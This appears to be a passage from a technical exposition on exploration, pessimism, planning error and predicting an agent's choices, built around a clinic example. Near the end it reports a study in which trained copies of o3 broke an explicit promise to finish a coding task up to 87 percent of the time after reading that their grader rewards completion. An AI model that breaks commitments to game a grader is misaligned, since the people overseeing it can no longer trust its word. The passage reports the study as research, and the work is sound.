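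A finite sample from a policy that satisfies positivity can still be useless for learning about a rare action. If 1 patient in 1,000 gets B, a set of 1,000 records contains no cases of B about 37 percent of the time. Grounding is therefore likely to fail first for the actions the agent rarely takes.

### An unlucky start that lasts

An agent that keeps learning from its own patients can still fail to correct its mistakes. A *greedy* agent gives each new patient the treatment with the higher share of recoveries so far, then adds the result to its records. Each patient adds to the record of only one treatment, so an agent that underestimates the better treatment may stop giving it and never collect the results that would correct the estimate.

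Suppose the agent starts by giving each treatment to one patient. With probability 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, the patient on A does not recover and the patient on B does. A's share is then zero, and B's share can never fall to zero because it includes a success, so the agent never gives A again. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that greedy learners in general get stuck this way when every initial trial of the better action fails and at least one trial of the worse action succeeds.

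A longer trial period makes the trap less likely but does not remove it. Suppose that 10 of 20 patients recovered on A and 13 of 20 on B. The agent gives B, whose share drifts from 0.65 towards the true 0.55. It will reconsider A only if B's share falls to 0.50, which happens when B's failures equal its successes. B starts with six more successes than failures, and each new patient recovers with probability 0.55, so the chance that the failures ever catch up is (0.45/0.55)⁶, or 30 percent. In the other 70 percent of cases, the agent gives B forever and never corrects its false belief about A, even as its belief about B becomes more accurate.

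The unlucky clinic, with 11 recoveries on A and 13 on B, is a borderline case because A's recorded share equals B's true rate of 0.55. B's recorded share is certain to fall to 0.55 eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that if an agent is greedy after a trial period of fixed length, however long, there is always some probability that it settles on a worse action, so its expected total regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that a greedy agent that learns about one action from the results of another can also become permanently stuck on a "decoy", an inferior action that would be the best one in some other possible world where it gave exactly the same results.

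Greedy agents do well in some settings, though. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that they get "free" exploration when there are many actions. An agent with hundreds of treatments to try drops each one that seems to work poorly and tries another, so it will probably find a good one. Earlier work found that greedy agents are also near-optimal in some problems where situations vary, since treating different kinds of patient can mean trying different treatments. The clinic has two treatments and one kind of patient, so neither exception applies.

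### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

If a greedy agent overestimates a treatment, it gives the treatment to patients, and their outcomes correct the estimate. If it underestimates a treatment, it stops giving it and gets no more data about it. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates of rejected actions. Continued learning corrects the optimizer's curse, which inflates the estimate of the chosen action, but it doesn't correct the estimates of actions the agent has stopped trying.

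Game theorists call this condition a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it. However often the players repeat the game, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. An agent that always gives B, knows that B cures 55 percent, and wrongly believes that A cures 50 percent is in the same position, with nature as the other player.

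Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs of this kind "superstitions". They argue that one also underlies the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that past data can mislead a government about a new policy because people change their behaviour when policy changes. A government that acts on its superstition will at least see the results, but a clinic that avoids a treatment because of a superstition won't see how the treatment would have worked.

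Better reasoning about the evidence does not solve the problem. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that is very favourable to Bayesian learners. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it as an answer to whether two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree. They will if the first person's prior gives some probability to everything that the second considers possible. If the second person's probabilities are the true ones, then with probability 1 the total variation distance between the first person's predictions of the whole future and the true probabilities shrinks to zero. *Compatible Measures and Merging* says that the first person's probabilities "merge" to the true ones.

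But the theorem, like the limit on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor, covers only the data that the learner observes, and an agent's actions affect those data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the same restriction for AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI's estimate of a policy's value is guaranteed to converge to the true value only while AIXI follows that policy.

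Leike and Hutter use this gap to construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains the construction. It starts with any policy and pairs every possible world with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The twins get almost all of the prior weight. Nothing the agent sees while following the policy can distinguish a world from its twin, so its belief that deviating would end all reward never weakens. The agent deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. With such a prior, an agent choosing between treatments could stay forever with any treatment that sometimes works. Leike and Hutter stress that this applies to Bayesian agents in general, not only to AIXI.

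A dogmatic prior is artificial, but Bayesian agents with ordinary priors can also stop exploring too soon. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that at some point the agent judges its current policy good enough and expects to lose more by exploring further than it would gain. Suppose an agent knows that B cures 55 percent of patients, and believes that A cures 60 percent with probability 0.02 and only 35 percent otherwise. Giving one patient A instead of B lowers expected recoveries by 0.195. If that single patient revealed A's exact rate, the agent would have a 0.02 chance of gaining 0.05 expected recoveries on every later patient. If each patient counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, all the later patients together count nine times as much as the first, and the expected gain is 0.009. The trial would be worthwhile only if each patient counted for at least about 99.5 percent as much as the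 one before. Given its beliefs, the agent is right not to try A, so if A does cure 60 percent, the agent will never find out.

### Do language models explore enough?

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave language models a problem very like the clinic's. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed an arithmetic question to one of two assistants, one that answered correctly 60 percent of the time and one that did so 50 percent of the time. The model could see how often it had used each assistant and how well each had done. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly committed to one assistant within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm usually ended up favouring the better assistant.

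Smaller models left many options untried. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had three of Google's Gemma 2 models press ten buttons with unknown payoffs over 50 steps. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40 percent of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 percent. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action paid badly. The largest mostly avoided this but was still greedy, favoring the action that had paid best so far.

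An agent can fail to explore even when it intends to. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning traces and acted on that intention, but the experiments they picked stayed close to those already in the prompt. Stating an intention to explore was therefore not associated with rarer or more novel choices. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. The models also overreacted to new data rather than holding to their prior beliefs, which is how an unlucky start harms later choices.

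Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that models explored less when the options had informative labels. This helped when the labels matched the rewards and did severe harm when they didn't. For example, a model choosing between two drugs might settle early on the one with the more promising name.

Training can increase or reduce exploration. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on such problems made their models explore more, though still not enough. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models scored better largely because they had learned to exploit what they knew in more sophisticated ways. Some outperformed the exploration algorithm they had learned to imitate, even though they gave up on actions too early after a few bad results. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed models in unfamiliar environments with no task and measured how many checkpoints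 they discovered. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks cut the share one small model discovered from 28.5 to 18.8 percent, presumably because only finishing a task earned reward.

Newer models err in different directions. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. On an artificial set of candidates, simple scripted strategies used 24 to 38 percent of their measurements for re-testing. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 percent, and did worse mainly because they never reached the better candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 44 percent, was close to the scripted range. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 percent. It explored about as well as the simplest script but often chose a winner based on one high reading, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. All five models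 ended with a worse candidate than the simplest script did.

Karim and Keon also found that a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models that re-tested too much, while a tidy summary of past readings barely changed it. These models seem to have re-tested because they failed to generate new candidates, rather than because they misjudged how much testing they needed.

There is good evidence that language models tend to explore too little, but the tendency varies widely with the model and the task. Most of these studies tested models without tools. A model that can write code can run an exploration algorithm and use its output to choose actions, although Akke and colleagues found that a statistical tool only partly fixed the problem.

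### Optimism for agents that can experiment

The algorithm that Choi and colleagues used for comparison ranks actions by an *upper confidence bound*, the estimate plus an allowance for its uncertainty. If both recorded shares equal the true rates in the clinic with 980 patients on A and 20 on B, an allowance of two standard errors gives A a bound of 0.63 and B a bound of 0.77. An agent using this optimistic rule therefore gives the next patient B, while a greedy agent would choose A and leave its belief about B untested. The allowance for B shrinks as more patients receive B, and if B keeps doing worse than A, the optimistic agent returns to A.

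The allowance has to widen slowly as the number of patients grows. *Bandit Social Learning* shows that an agent using intervals of any fixed width always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action. In another approach, which dates back to Thompson's 1933 paper, the agent chooses each treatment with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the better one. A treatment with few records then keeps a fair chance of being chosen until the evidence against it is strong.

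Exploration means that some patients get a treatment that the agent expects to be worse. An agent that explores at random is also harder for an observer to predict from one patient to the next, but its records satisfy positivity, so the observer can use them to work out what both treatments do.

### Pessimism for agents that cannot

Many agents learn from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment, a setting known as *offline reinforcement learning*. Chen and colleagues use an extreme example to show why plug-in agents do badly in this setting. One action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and each observation has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain many observations of the good action and one of the bad action. With probability about 0.16, that one observation is above 1 and the agent picks the bad action. Adding any number of observations of the good action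 barely changes this probability.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means ranking actions by a lower confidence bound (the estimate minus an allowance for its uncertainty). An action with few records gets a large deduction, so it is chosen only if its estimate is much higher than its rivals'. Shrinkage instead moves a poorly supported estimate towards the average, which can raise or lower it.

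The guarantee assumes the allowances are wide enough that every action's true value lies within its allowance of its estimate. The best action's true value is then at most its lower bound plus twice its allowance. The chosen action's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's because the agent picked the action with the highest lower bound. The regret is therefore at most twice the best action's allowance, however poor the data on the other actions.

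With N records, A actions, and errors like those in the example, Chen and colleagues give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ once N is large enough:

regret ≤ 4 √(C* ln(4A/δ)/N)

Here C* is 1 divided by the share of the records that contain the best action. In the clinic, C* is 1.02 if A is the better treatment and 50 if B is, so the bound is seven times as large if B is better. A pessimistic agent does well when the people whose decisions were recorded mostly chose the best action.

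The main guarantee for agents that act over many steps has the same form. Now C* is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, between how often the best policy reaches the pair and how often the data contain it. Let S be the number of situations and γ the weight of a reward relative to one that arrives a step earlier, with every reward between 0 and 1. A pessimistic planner comes within ε of the best achievable value with high probability if it has of the order of

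S × C*/((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, apart from a logarithmic factor. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a matching lower bound, so no other method can promise the same accuracy with substantially fewer. If the data come from near-experts, C* is close to 1 and the number of available actions drops out of the requirement.

Chi and colleagues point out that this number can be far smaller than the S²A transition probabilities that describe the environment. With 1,000 situations and 10 actions, there are ten million such probabilities. Most of the agent's beliefs may therefore be badly wrong even when its policy is nearly the best possible.

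### What pessimism costs

Suppose the clinic's agent subtracts two standard errors from each share. With both shares at their true values, it compares 0.57 for A with 0.33 for B. For the agent to choose B, B's recorded share must be ahead by about 0.19, which happens about 2 percent of the time. But if B really cured 65 percent of patients, a pessimistic agent would still reject it 89 percent of the time. (These figures use the true standard errors, which the agent would have to estimate.)

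| B's true recovery rate | Agent | How often it gives A | Expected recoveries lost per 1,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Plug-in | 67% | 16 |
| 0.55 | Pessimistic | 98% | 0.8 |
| 0.65 | Plug-in | 32% | 16 |
| 0.65 | Pessimistic | 89% | 44 |

If these are the only two possibilities, pessimism loses fewer recoveries on average only when the chance that A is better exceeds about 65 percent. Someone who knows that experienced doctors chose A for good reasons may well be that confident, but knowing that B was rarely tried only because it was in short supply gives no grounds for such confidence.

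Pessimism makes an agent's choice easier to predict. An observer who knows only that 980 patients took A and 20 took B can predict that a pessimistic agent will give A, and will be right 98 percent of the time in the first case and 89 percent in the second. In the second case, A is the worse treatment, so the agent usually chooses wrongly. A plug-in agent would choose correctly far more often there, but an observer who didn't know the true rates could hardly predict which treatment it would give.

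Pessimism can also make a superstition permanent. If the agent keeps learning from its own patients, it keeps giving them A, so its allowance for A shrinks further while B stays as uncertain as before. *Bandit Social Learning* concludes that pessimism is not a productive way to explore.

### Acting only when the advantage exceeds the error

Zhu and colleagues prove that watching an agent fail may not show its designers whether its beliefs or its decision rule was at fault. A clinic with three treatments illustrates their construction. A placebo cures nobody, an injection cures everybody, and a pill cures some unknown share of patients. The agent believes that none of them works. Its decision rule never considers injections, and it breaks ties in favour of the placebo. It therefore always gives the placebo, and nobody recovers.

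If the pill cures 90 percent, correct beliefs would have led the agent to the pill, and false beliefs account for nine tenths of the loss. If the pill cures 10 percent, correct beliefs would have gained little, and most of the loss comes from the agent's rule, which ignores injections. The records are identical in both cases because nobody ever took the pill. Even with unlimited records, an observer who knows the agent's beliefs and rule completely can't tell how much of the loss each caused. In the worst case, no estimate of the rule's share does better than guessing one half. The agent's beliefs about the one treatment it gives are perfectly accurate.

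Trying an untried action reveals effects that passive records can't show. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in the effect of one untried action. They correctly identified which part was at fault 50 percent of the time from passive records, no better than chance, and every time with targeted trials.

The Dual-Frontier method starts from a reference behaviour, such as the clinic's usual treatment, and allows a change only if the predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the error in that prediction. If a change looks promising but the bound is too wide, the agent keeps its usual behaviour and gathers evidence about that comparison. Suppose A's recorded share is 0.60 over 980 patients and B's is 0.65 over 20. The predicted advantage is 0.05 and two standard errors of the difference are about 0.22, so the agent keeps giving A and marks B for testing. If B's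 share stayed at 0.65, two standard errors would shrink to 0.05 after about 600 patients on B. A purely pessimistic agent would also give A today, but it would not plan to test whether that choice was wrong.

The method limits the number of harmful changes the agent accepts, as a share of all the changes it considers. So if the limit is 5 percent and the agent accepts only one change in ten, up to half of the accepted changes could be harmful without breaking the guarantee. In the simulations, the method did much better than that, reducing harmful uses of the learned model from 5.1 to 0.3 percent over 11,520 decisions.

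Zhu and colleagues then tested the rule on language models that call software tools. A second model predicted the consequences of each call and proposed revisions, and the rules being compared differed only in which revisions they allowed. The table gives the average task success rate across three benchmarks.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the predictions | 63% | 74% |
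| Always trust the predictions | 51% | 51% |
| Pessimistic rule | 76% | 77% |
| Dual-Frontier | 92% | 92% |

Always trusting the predictions did the most harm on a function-calling benchmark, where it cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 76 to 22 percent. Dual-Frontier used the same predictions and proposed revisions and reached a success rate of 79 percent.

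## How errors add up in plans of many steps

So far, each patient has needed only one decision. But many treatments last for months, and each choice affects the situation the agent faces at the next one. The agent must then judge whole plans, and small errors about single steps can combine into a large error about a plan.

### Situations, transitions and plans

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It lists the possible situations (usually called states), the actions available in each, and the reward for each action in each situation. It also gives *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next situation. These depend only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. A task may last a fixed number of steps, called its *horizon* H, or go on indefinitely, with later rewards given less weight. The value of a plan is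 the expected total of its rewards.

Suppose the clinic sees each patient once a month for ten months. The patient is either well or ill, and each month the patient is well earns a reward of 1. The agent's *transition model* is its beliefs about how each treatment changes the patient's chance of being well next month. In small tasks, the agent can learn this model by counting what followed each action. For an action that nobody has tried, the formula in Luo, Xu and colleagues' *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives every next situation the same probability. A plug-in agent works out the best plan for the learned model and follows it in the real clinic.

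### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* bounds how far such an agent can misjudge a plan. Luo and colleagues credit Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh with first proving it in 2002. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and each of its transition beliefs is within total variation distance e of the truth.

Imagine the real patient and the agent's imagined patient side by side, starting in the same condition and following the same plan. The true and believed distributions of the next situation share at least 1 − e of their probability, so we can pair the two patients in a way that separates them with probability at most e at each step. After t steps, they have separated with probability at most te. Until then they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most R per step. The agent therefore misjudges the expected reward after t steps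 by at most teR. The first reward comes before any transition, so the total error is at most

Re × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = H(H − 1)Re/2

With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and e = 0.01, the agent can misjudge a plan's value by up to 0.45 out of a possible 10. As with single choices, the possible error doubles when the agent compares two plans, so the plan that looks best is at most 0.90 worse than the best one.

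The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer plan has more steps at which to go wrong and more rewards still to come after each one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overstates this growth, since two patients who have already separated cannot separate again. They are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ. Summing the remaining probabilities gives a limit of R × (H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e), which no general bound can improve. For R = 1 and e = 0.01, the two limits are:

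| Steps | Usual limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 1,000 |

Errors build up more slowly if only the final outcome counts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers agents that simulate each candidate plan and then score the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Their error is at most He plus any error in the scoring. For ten steps and e = 0.01, this limit is 0.10 before scoring error. The limit for an agent that learns to predict the score directly has no factor of H, but its predictions may still have large errors.

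If a task has no fixed length, errors may accumulate without limit. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues study tasks that last until the agent reaches a goal in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*. For example, suppose a clinic treats each patient until cured, and believes that a drug cures 1 percent of patients a month when it cures nobody. The clinic's belief is off by only 0.01, but it expects treatment to last 100 months on average when treatment will never end.

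### When errors cancel

Lobel and Parr show that their limit is exact using an example with only two situations. In the clinic's terms, a patient who is well stays well, but the agent believes that 1 percent of well patients fall ill each month and never recover. It therefore expects 9.56 healthy months out of 10 instead of all 10. Every error is in the same direction, and each imagined relapse removes all later rewards.

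Errors do less damage in most environments. If ill patients can recover, a relapse that the agent wrongly predicts removes only a few healthy months from its forecast. Suppose that each month 10 percent of healthy patients fall ill and half of ill patients recover, but the agent estimates the first figure at 11 percent, a typical error for an estimate from 900 patients. The agent then misjudges a patient's chance of being well in any given month by less than 0.014, however far ahead it looks. Over ten months, it misjudges the expected number of healthy months by 0.12.

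Errors in opposite directions also offset each other. For example, a disease might have no recovery and a 2 percent risk of relapse each month, and an agent might estimate each month's risk from separate data, with an equal chance of being 1 percentage point too high or too low. If all nine errors were in the same direction, the agent would misjudge the ten-month total by about 0.4, but its typical error is only about 0.15. If the agent instead uses a single estimate for every month, it repeats the same error each time, so the errors don't cancel.

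Comparing plans removes more of the error. If two plans include the same treatment for the first eight months, a mistaken belief about those months shifts both plans' estimated values by about the same amount, so most of that error cancels in the comparison.

### How much data a good plan needs

Suppose the agent can try any action in any situation as often as it likes, perhaps in a simulator, so that coverage of actions is not a problem. Let γ again be the weight of a reward relative to one that arrives a step earlier, so that the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N combinations of situation and action, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the agent needs of the order of

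N log(N/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total to estimate the best achievable value after every action to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. No method can do it with substantially fewer.

An agent that acts on good estimates of value can still lose a little at every step, so its plan may not be as good as its estimates. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, showed that a plug-in agent avoids this extra loss. If it finds the best plan for its learned model, a sample of the same order as the one needed for good value estimates is enough to bring that plan within ε of the best. Their proof covers values of ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), and Chen and colleagues proved the result for every useful level of accuracy.

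Halving the error ε takes four times as many samples, and doubling the effective horizon at the same ε takes eight times as many. But doubling the horizon also doubles the highest possible value, so keeping the error at the same fraction of that value takes only twice as many.

For a task with a fixed horizon of H steps, S situations and A actions, Chen and colleagues give a total on the order of SAH⁴/ε². The extra factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ at every step, so the agent has to learn them separately for each one.

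Bringing the total error of an H-step plan down to ε takes about H³/ε² samples of each transition. The variance of the plan's total reward is at most H², and it is the sum of the variances that the individual steps contribute. Each step therefore contributes at most H on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √H. With n samples of each transition, the error per step is about √H/√n, and the errors over H steps add up to H^1.5/√n, which equals ε when n is H³/ε². A cruder argument allows an error of H/√n at each step, because future rewards can vary by as much as H. The total is then H²/√n, which requires H⁴/ε² samples, a factor of H more.

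Azar and colleagues prove that this many samples are necessary by using situations that usually repeat at the next step. For example, a patient who stays well each month with probability 0.99 will be well for 100 months on average, while a patient who does so with probability 0.98 will be well for only 50. An agent needs many observations to tell these two patients apart, and it repeats any small error in the probability every month.

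### Good values from a poor model

As in offline learning, these numbers can be too small for learning the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely situations, and the agent has tried it 100 times. At least 900 of the situations are missing from its records, so its belief is at a total variation distance of at least 0.90 from the truth, and the simulation lemma guarantees almost nothing. But to value the action, the agent needs only the average value of the 1,000 situations. The situations it reached are a random sample of them, so if their values lie between 0 and 1, it can estimate that average with a standard error of at most 0.05.

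This reasoning assumes that the values were fixed before the agent saw its data. But a planner chooses its plan using the same data, so its estimate of that plan is subject to the optimizer's curse. Agarwal and colleagues address this in their proof with altered copies of the learned model, each of which leaves out the records from one situation. If a copy is suitably adjusted, its values barely differ from the original model's, and the omitted records can be used to check them almost as if they were fresh data.

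The agent with 100 samples can estimate the value of its action reasonably well, but it cannot predict which of the 1,000 situations will come next, or even identify which are possible.

### How planners find a model's errors

The optimizer's curse can be strong in planning because there are so many possible plans. Two treatments and ten monthly decisions give 1,024 fixed sequences. If the errors in the sequences' estimated values were independent and normal, the largest error would average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Sequences that share treatments also share errors, so the actual average is smaller.

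A planner can also choose actions that lead to a situation where the model is wrong and exploit the same error repeatedly. Suppose five patients have each tried a third drug for a month and one went into lasting remission, although the true chance is 2 percent a month. At least one remission among five such patients happens about 10 percent of the time. The agent now believes the chance is 20 percent a month. It expects 87 percent of patients to be in remission after nine months of treatment, but only 17 percent will be. A plan that relies on this drug may look far better than any plan based on well-tested treatments.

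*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Exploitability is nearly unavoidable when the agent may use any policy, including those whose rule changes over time. Unless all policies are equally good in the model or in the environment, the model must either rank every pair as the environment does or reverse at least one. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not always help.

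The theorem does not limit how much value a reversal can lose, and the two policies may be almost equal in value. The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon" within which the agent can avoid larger reversals. The simple form of the simulation lemma gives a similar result. With e = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the model cannot reverse the order of two plans whose true values differ by more than 0.20 over five steps (4 percent of the highest possible value), 0.90 over ten (9 percent), or 3.80 over twenty (19 percent). A rule such as Dual-Frontier, which accepts a change only when its predicted advantage exceeds the possible error, would therefore have to require a larger advantage for longer plans.

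### Looking less far ahead

An agent with little data may do better by planning as if the future mattered less than it does. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) compare this to avoiding overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. If an agent knows the rewards and cares only about the next one, its choice does not depend on its transition beliefs, so errors in those beliefs do no harm. As it looks further ahead, more policies can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With ten situations and two actions, the number can rise from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies. Chance errors in the data can then more easily make the wrong policy look best.

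The bound on the agent's loss has two parts. One is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The other is the loss from estimation error, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is usually intermediate, and it lengthens as data accumulate.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten situations and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen situations, with random probabilities. For each environment, they created 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with ten random actions per run. A plug-in agent then planned with values of γ between 0 and 0.99. They judged every resulting policy with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead.

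On average, the best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to looking only two or three steps ahead. It also tended to rise in almost every individual environment. No single γ worked well at every sample size, but an agent could come close to the best one by splitting its records into three parts and testing each value on records it had not used for planning.

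Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In a task where a robot explores a map for valuable rocks, the planner earned the most at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

The random environments probably favoured short horizons, because each action there leads to a random mixture of situations and its effects fade within a few steps. But if a treatment makes patients feel worse for three months and then prevents relapse for years, an agent that looks two months ahead will reject it however much data it has. The results are consistent with the proof that plug-in planning over the full horizon is close to optimal, because the proof concerns the number of samples needed in the hardest environments, while the experiment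 measured average performance with very few samples.

### Errors in learned world models

Agents that control robots or play games often use a *world model*, a learned transition model that is usually a neural network. It predicts one step, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. For quantities such as position or blood pressure, the size of the error matters as well as its probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such errors can grow exponentially. If each step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2, the total error after ten steps is about 26. If each step multiplies it by 0.8, the total is only about 4.5.

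*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measured how prediction errors grow over many steps in benchmark tasks, including controlling a simulated hopping robot. In 16 of 18 setups, the errors of ordinary networks exploded as the predictions went on. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, prevented this by keeping the predicted states from growing out of control. The explosions therefore came partly from the networks' design, and more data might not have prevented them.

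Planning further ahead does not always make a planner much more optimistic. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that planners predicted with the return they received on a simulated navigation task. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans, an increase of only about a sixth, though the comparison did not use exactly the same set of world models at each length. The paper attributes this kind of optimism to the agent's estimate of rewards beyond the end of its plan, which was deliberately biased upwards.

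A better model may also leave behaviour unchanged. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut a world model's average squared error by a factor of 3.4, but the planner's reward showed no statistically significant change. Presumably the remaining errors seldom changed which action looked best, or something other than the model limited the planner. The differences between models still did not matter when the planner looked further ahead.

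Many agents limit this buildup of error by planning only a few steps ahead, carrying out the first action, and planning again from the situation they actually reach. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small difference between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that this was because of its short horizon and constant replanning. Replanning removes the accumulated error about where the agent is but does not correct the transition beliefs used to look ahead, so the agent can repeat the same mistake at the next step.

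Other remedies change the model or how the agent uses it. A network can predict several steps at once, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but Luo and colleagues note that this is harder to learn. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that train several models and rely less on uncertain predictions. But models trained on the same records can share an error, and comparing their predictions then doesn't reveal it.

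### Why a whole trajectory is harder to predict

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task. To predict it, an observer has to get every step right. Suppose a patient will pass through ten different situations, in each of which A is better than B by 0.05, and the agent has separate records for each situation, covering 200 patients per treatment. An observer who predicts A at every step will be right at any one step about 84 percent of the time, but right at all ten only about 18 percent of the time. If the agent instead faced the same situation ten times and used the same records, it would choose A every time or B every time, so the observer would be right at all ten steps about 84 percent of the time.

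An early wrong prediction also makes later ones irrelevant. Suppose the observer expects the agent to give A in the first month and continue it because the patient is well. The agent gives B instead, and the patient falls ill. The agent must now choose a treatment for an ill patient, a case the observer's predictions did not cover. The observer may have no idea what the agent will do next, even if they know exactly what it would do with a healthy patient.

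Lobel and Parr's argument sets a limit on this drift. If the observer's belief about the next situation is always within e of the truth, the predicted and true distributions still share at least (1 − e)ᵗ of their probability after t steps. After ten steps, this minimum is about 90 percent for e = 0.01 and 35 percent for e = 0.10. Different paths can also lead back to the same situation. If patients usually recover, a single early difference in treatment may not affect their condition a few months later.

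Chance makes exact trajectories hard to predict even for an observer who makes no errors. In the clinic where 10 percent of healthy patients fall ill each month and half of ill patients recover, the most likely record for a patient who starts well is ten healthy months in a row, but this happens only 39 percent of the time. The observer can still say with confidence that such patients will average 8.6 healthy months out of ten. An observer who sees the patient's actual condition before predicting each treatment avoids both the drift and the uncertainty from chance, and has to predict only one choice at a time.

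## Predicting the choice from what the agent learned

How well an observer can predict the agent's choice depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has the agent's records and rule can compute the choice. One who knows only the true recovery rates does best to predict A, and is right as often as the agent is. Someone with neither the records nor the true rates might have a separate sample of the same size from the same population, and predict whichever treatment leads in it. If each sample favours A with probability p, both samples favour the same treatment, and the prediction is right, with probability p² + (1 − p)².

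| Patients per treatment | Observer has the agent's records | Observer knows only the true rates | Observer has a separate sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 69% | 58% |
| 200 | 100% | 84% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 98% |

A larger separate sample would raise the values in the last column only to those in the column before it. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the agent's own sample, so knowing more about patients in general would not reduce it.

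Seeing part of the agent's records can greatly change the prediction. Suppose the observer knows the true rates and sees 100 of the agent's 200 records for each treatment, in which B leads by 0.05. The agent will give A only if A leads by more than 0.05 in the other half. This happens half the time, so the observer's confidence that the agent will give A drops from 84 to 50 percent.

Knowing what a language model has learned can make its choices much easier to predict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 on different sets of invented documents. The first set described the program that grades the model as rewarding task completion, and the second described it as rewarding honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. At a late stage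 of a training run without safety training, the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time after the first set and 9 percent after the second. If the two sets are equally likely, an observer who knows which one the copy learned from can predict its action about 89 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for an observer who does not. At an earlier stage the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the best guess was that the model would keep its promise, whichever set it had learned from.

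### Beliefs within a stated distance of the truth

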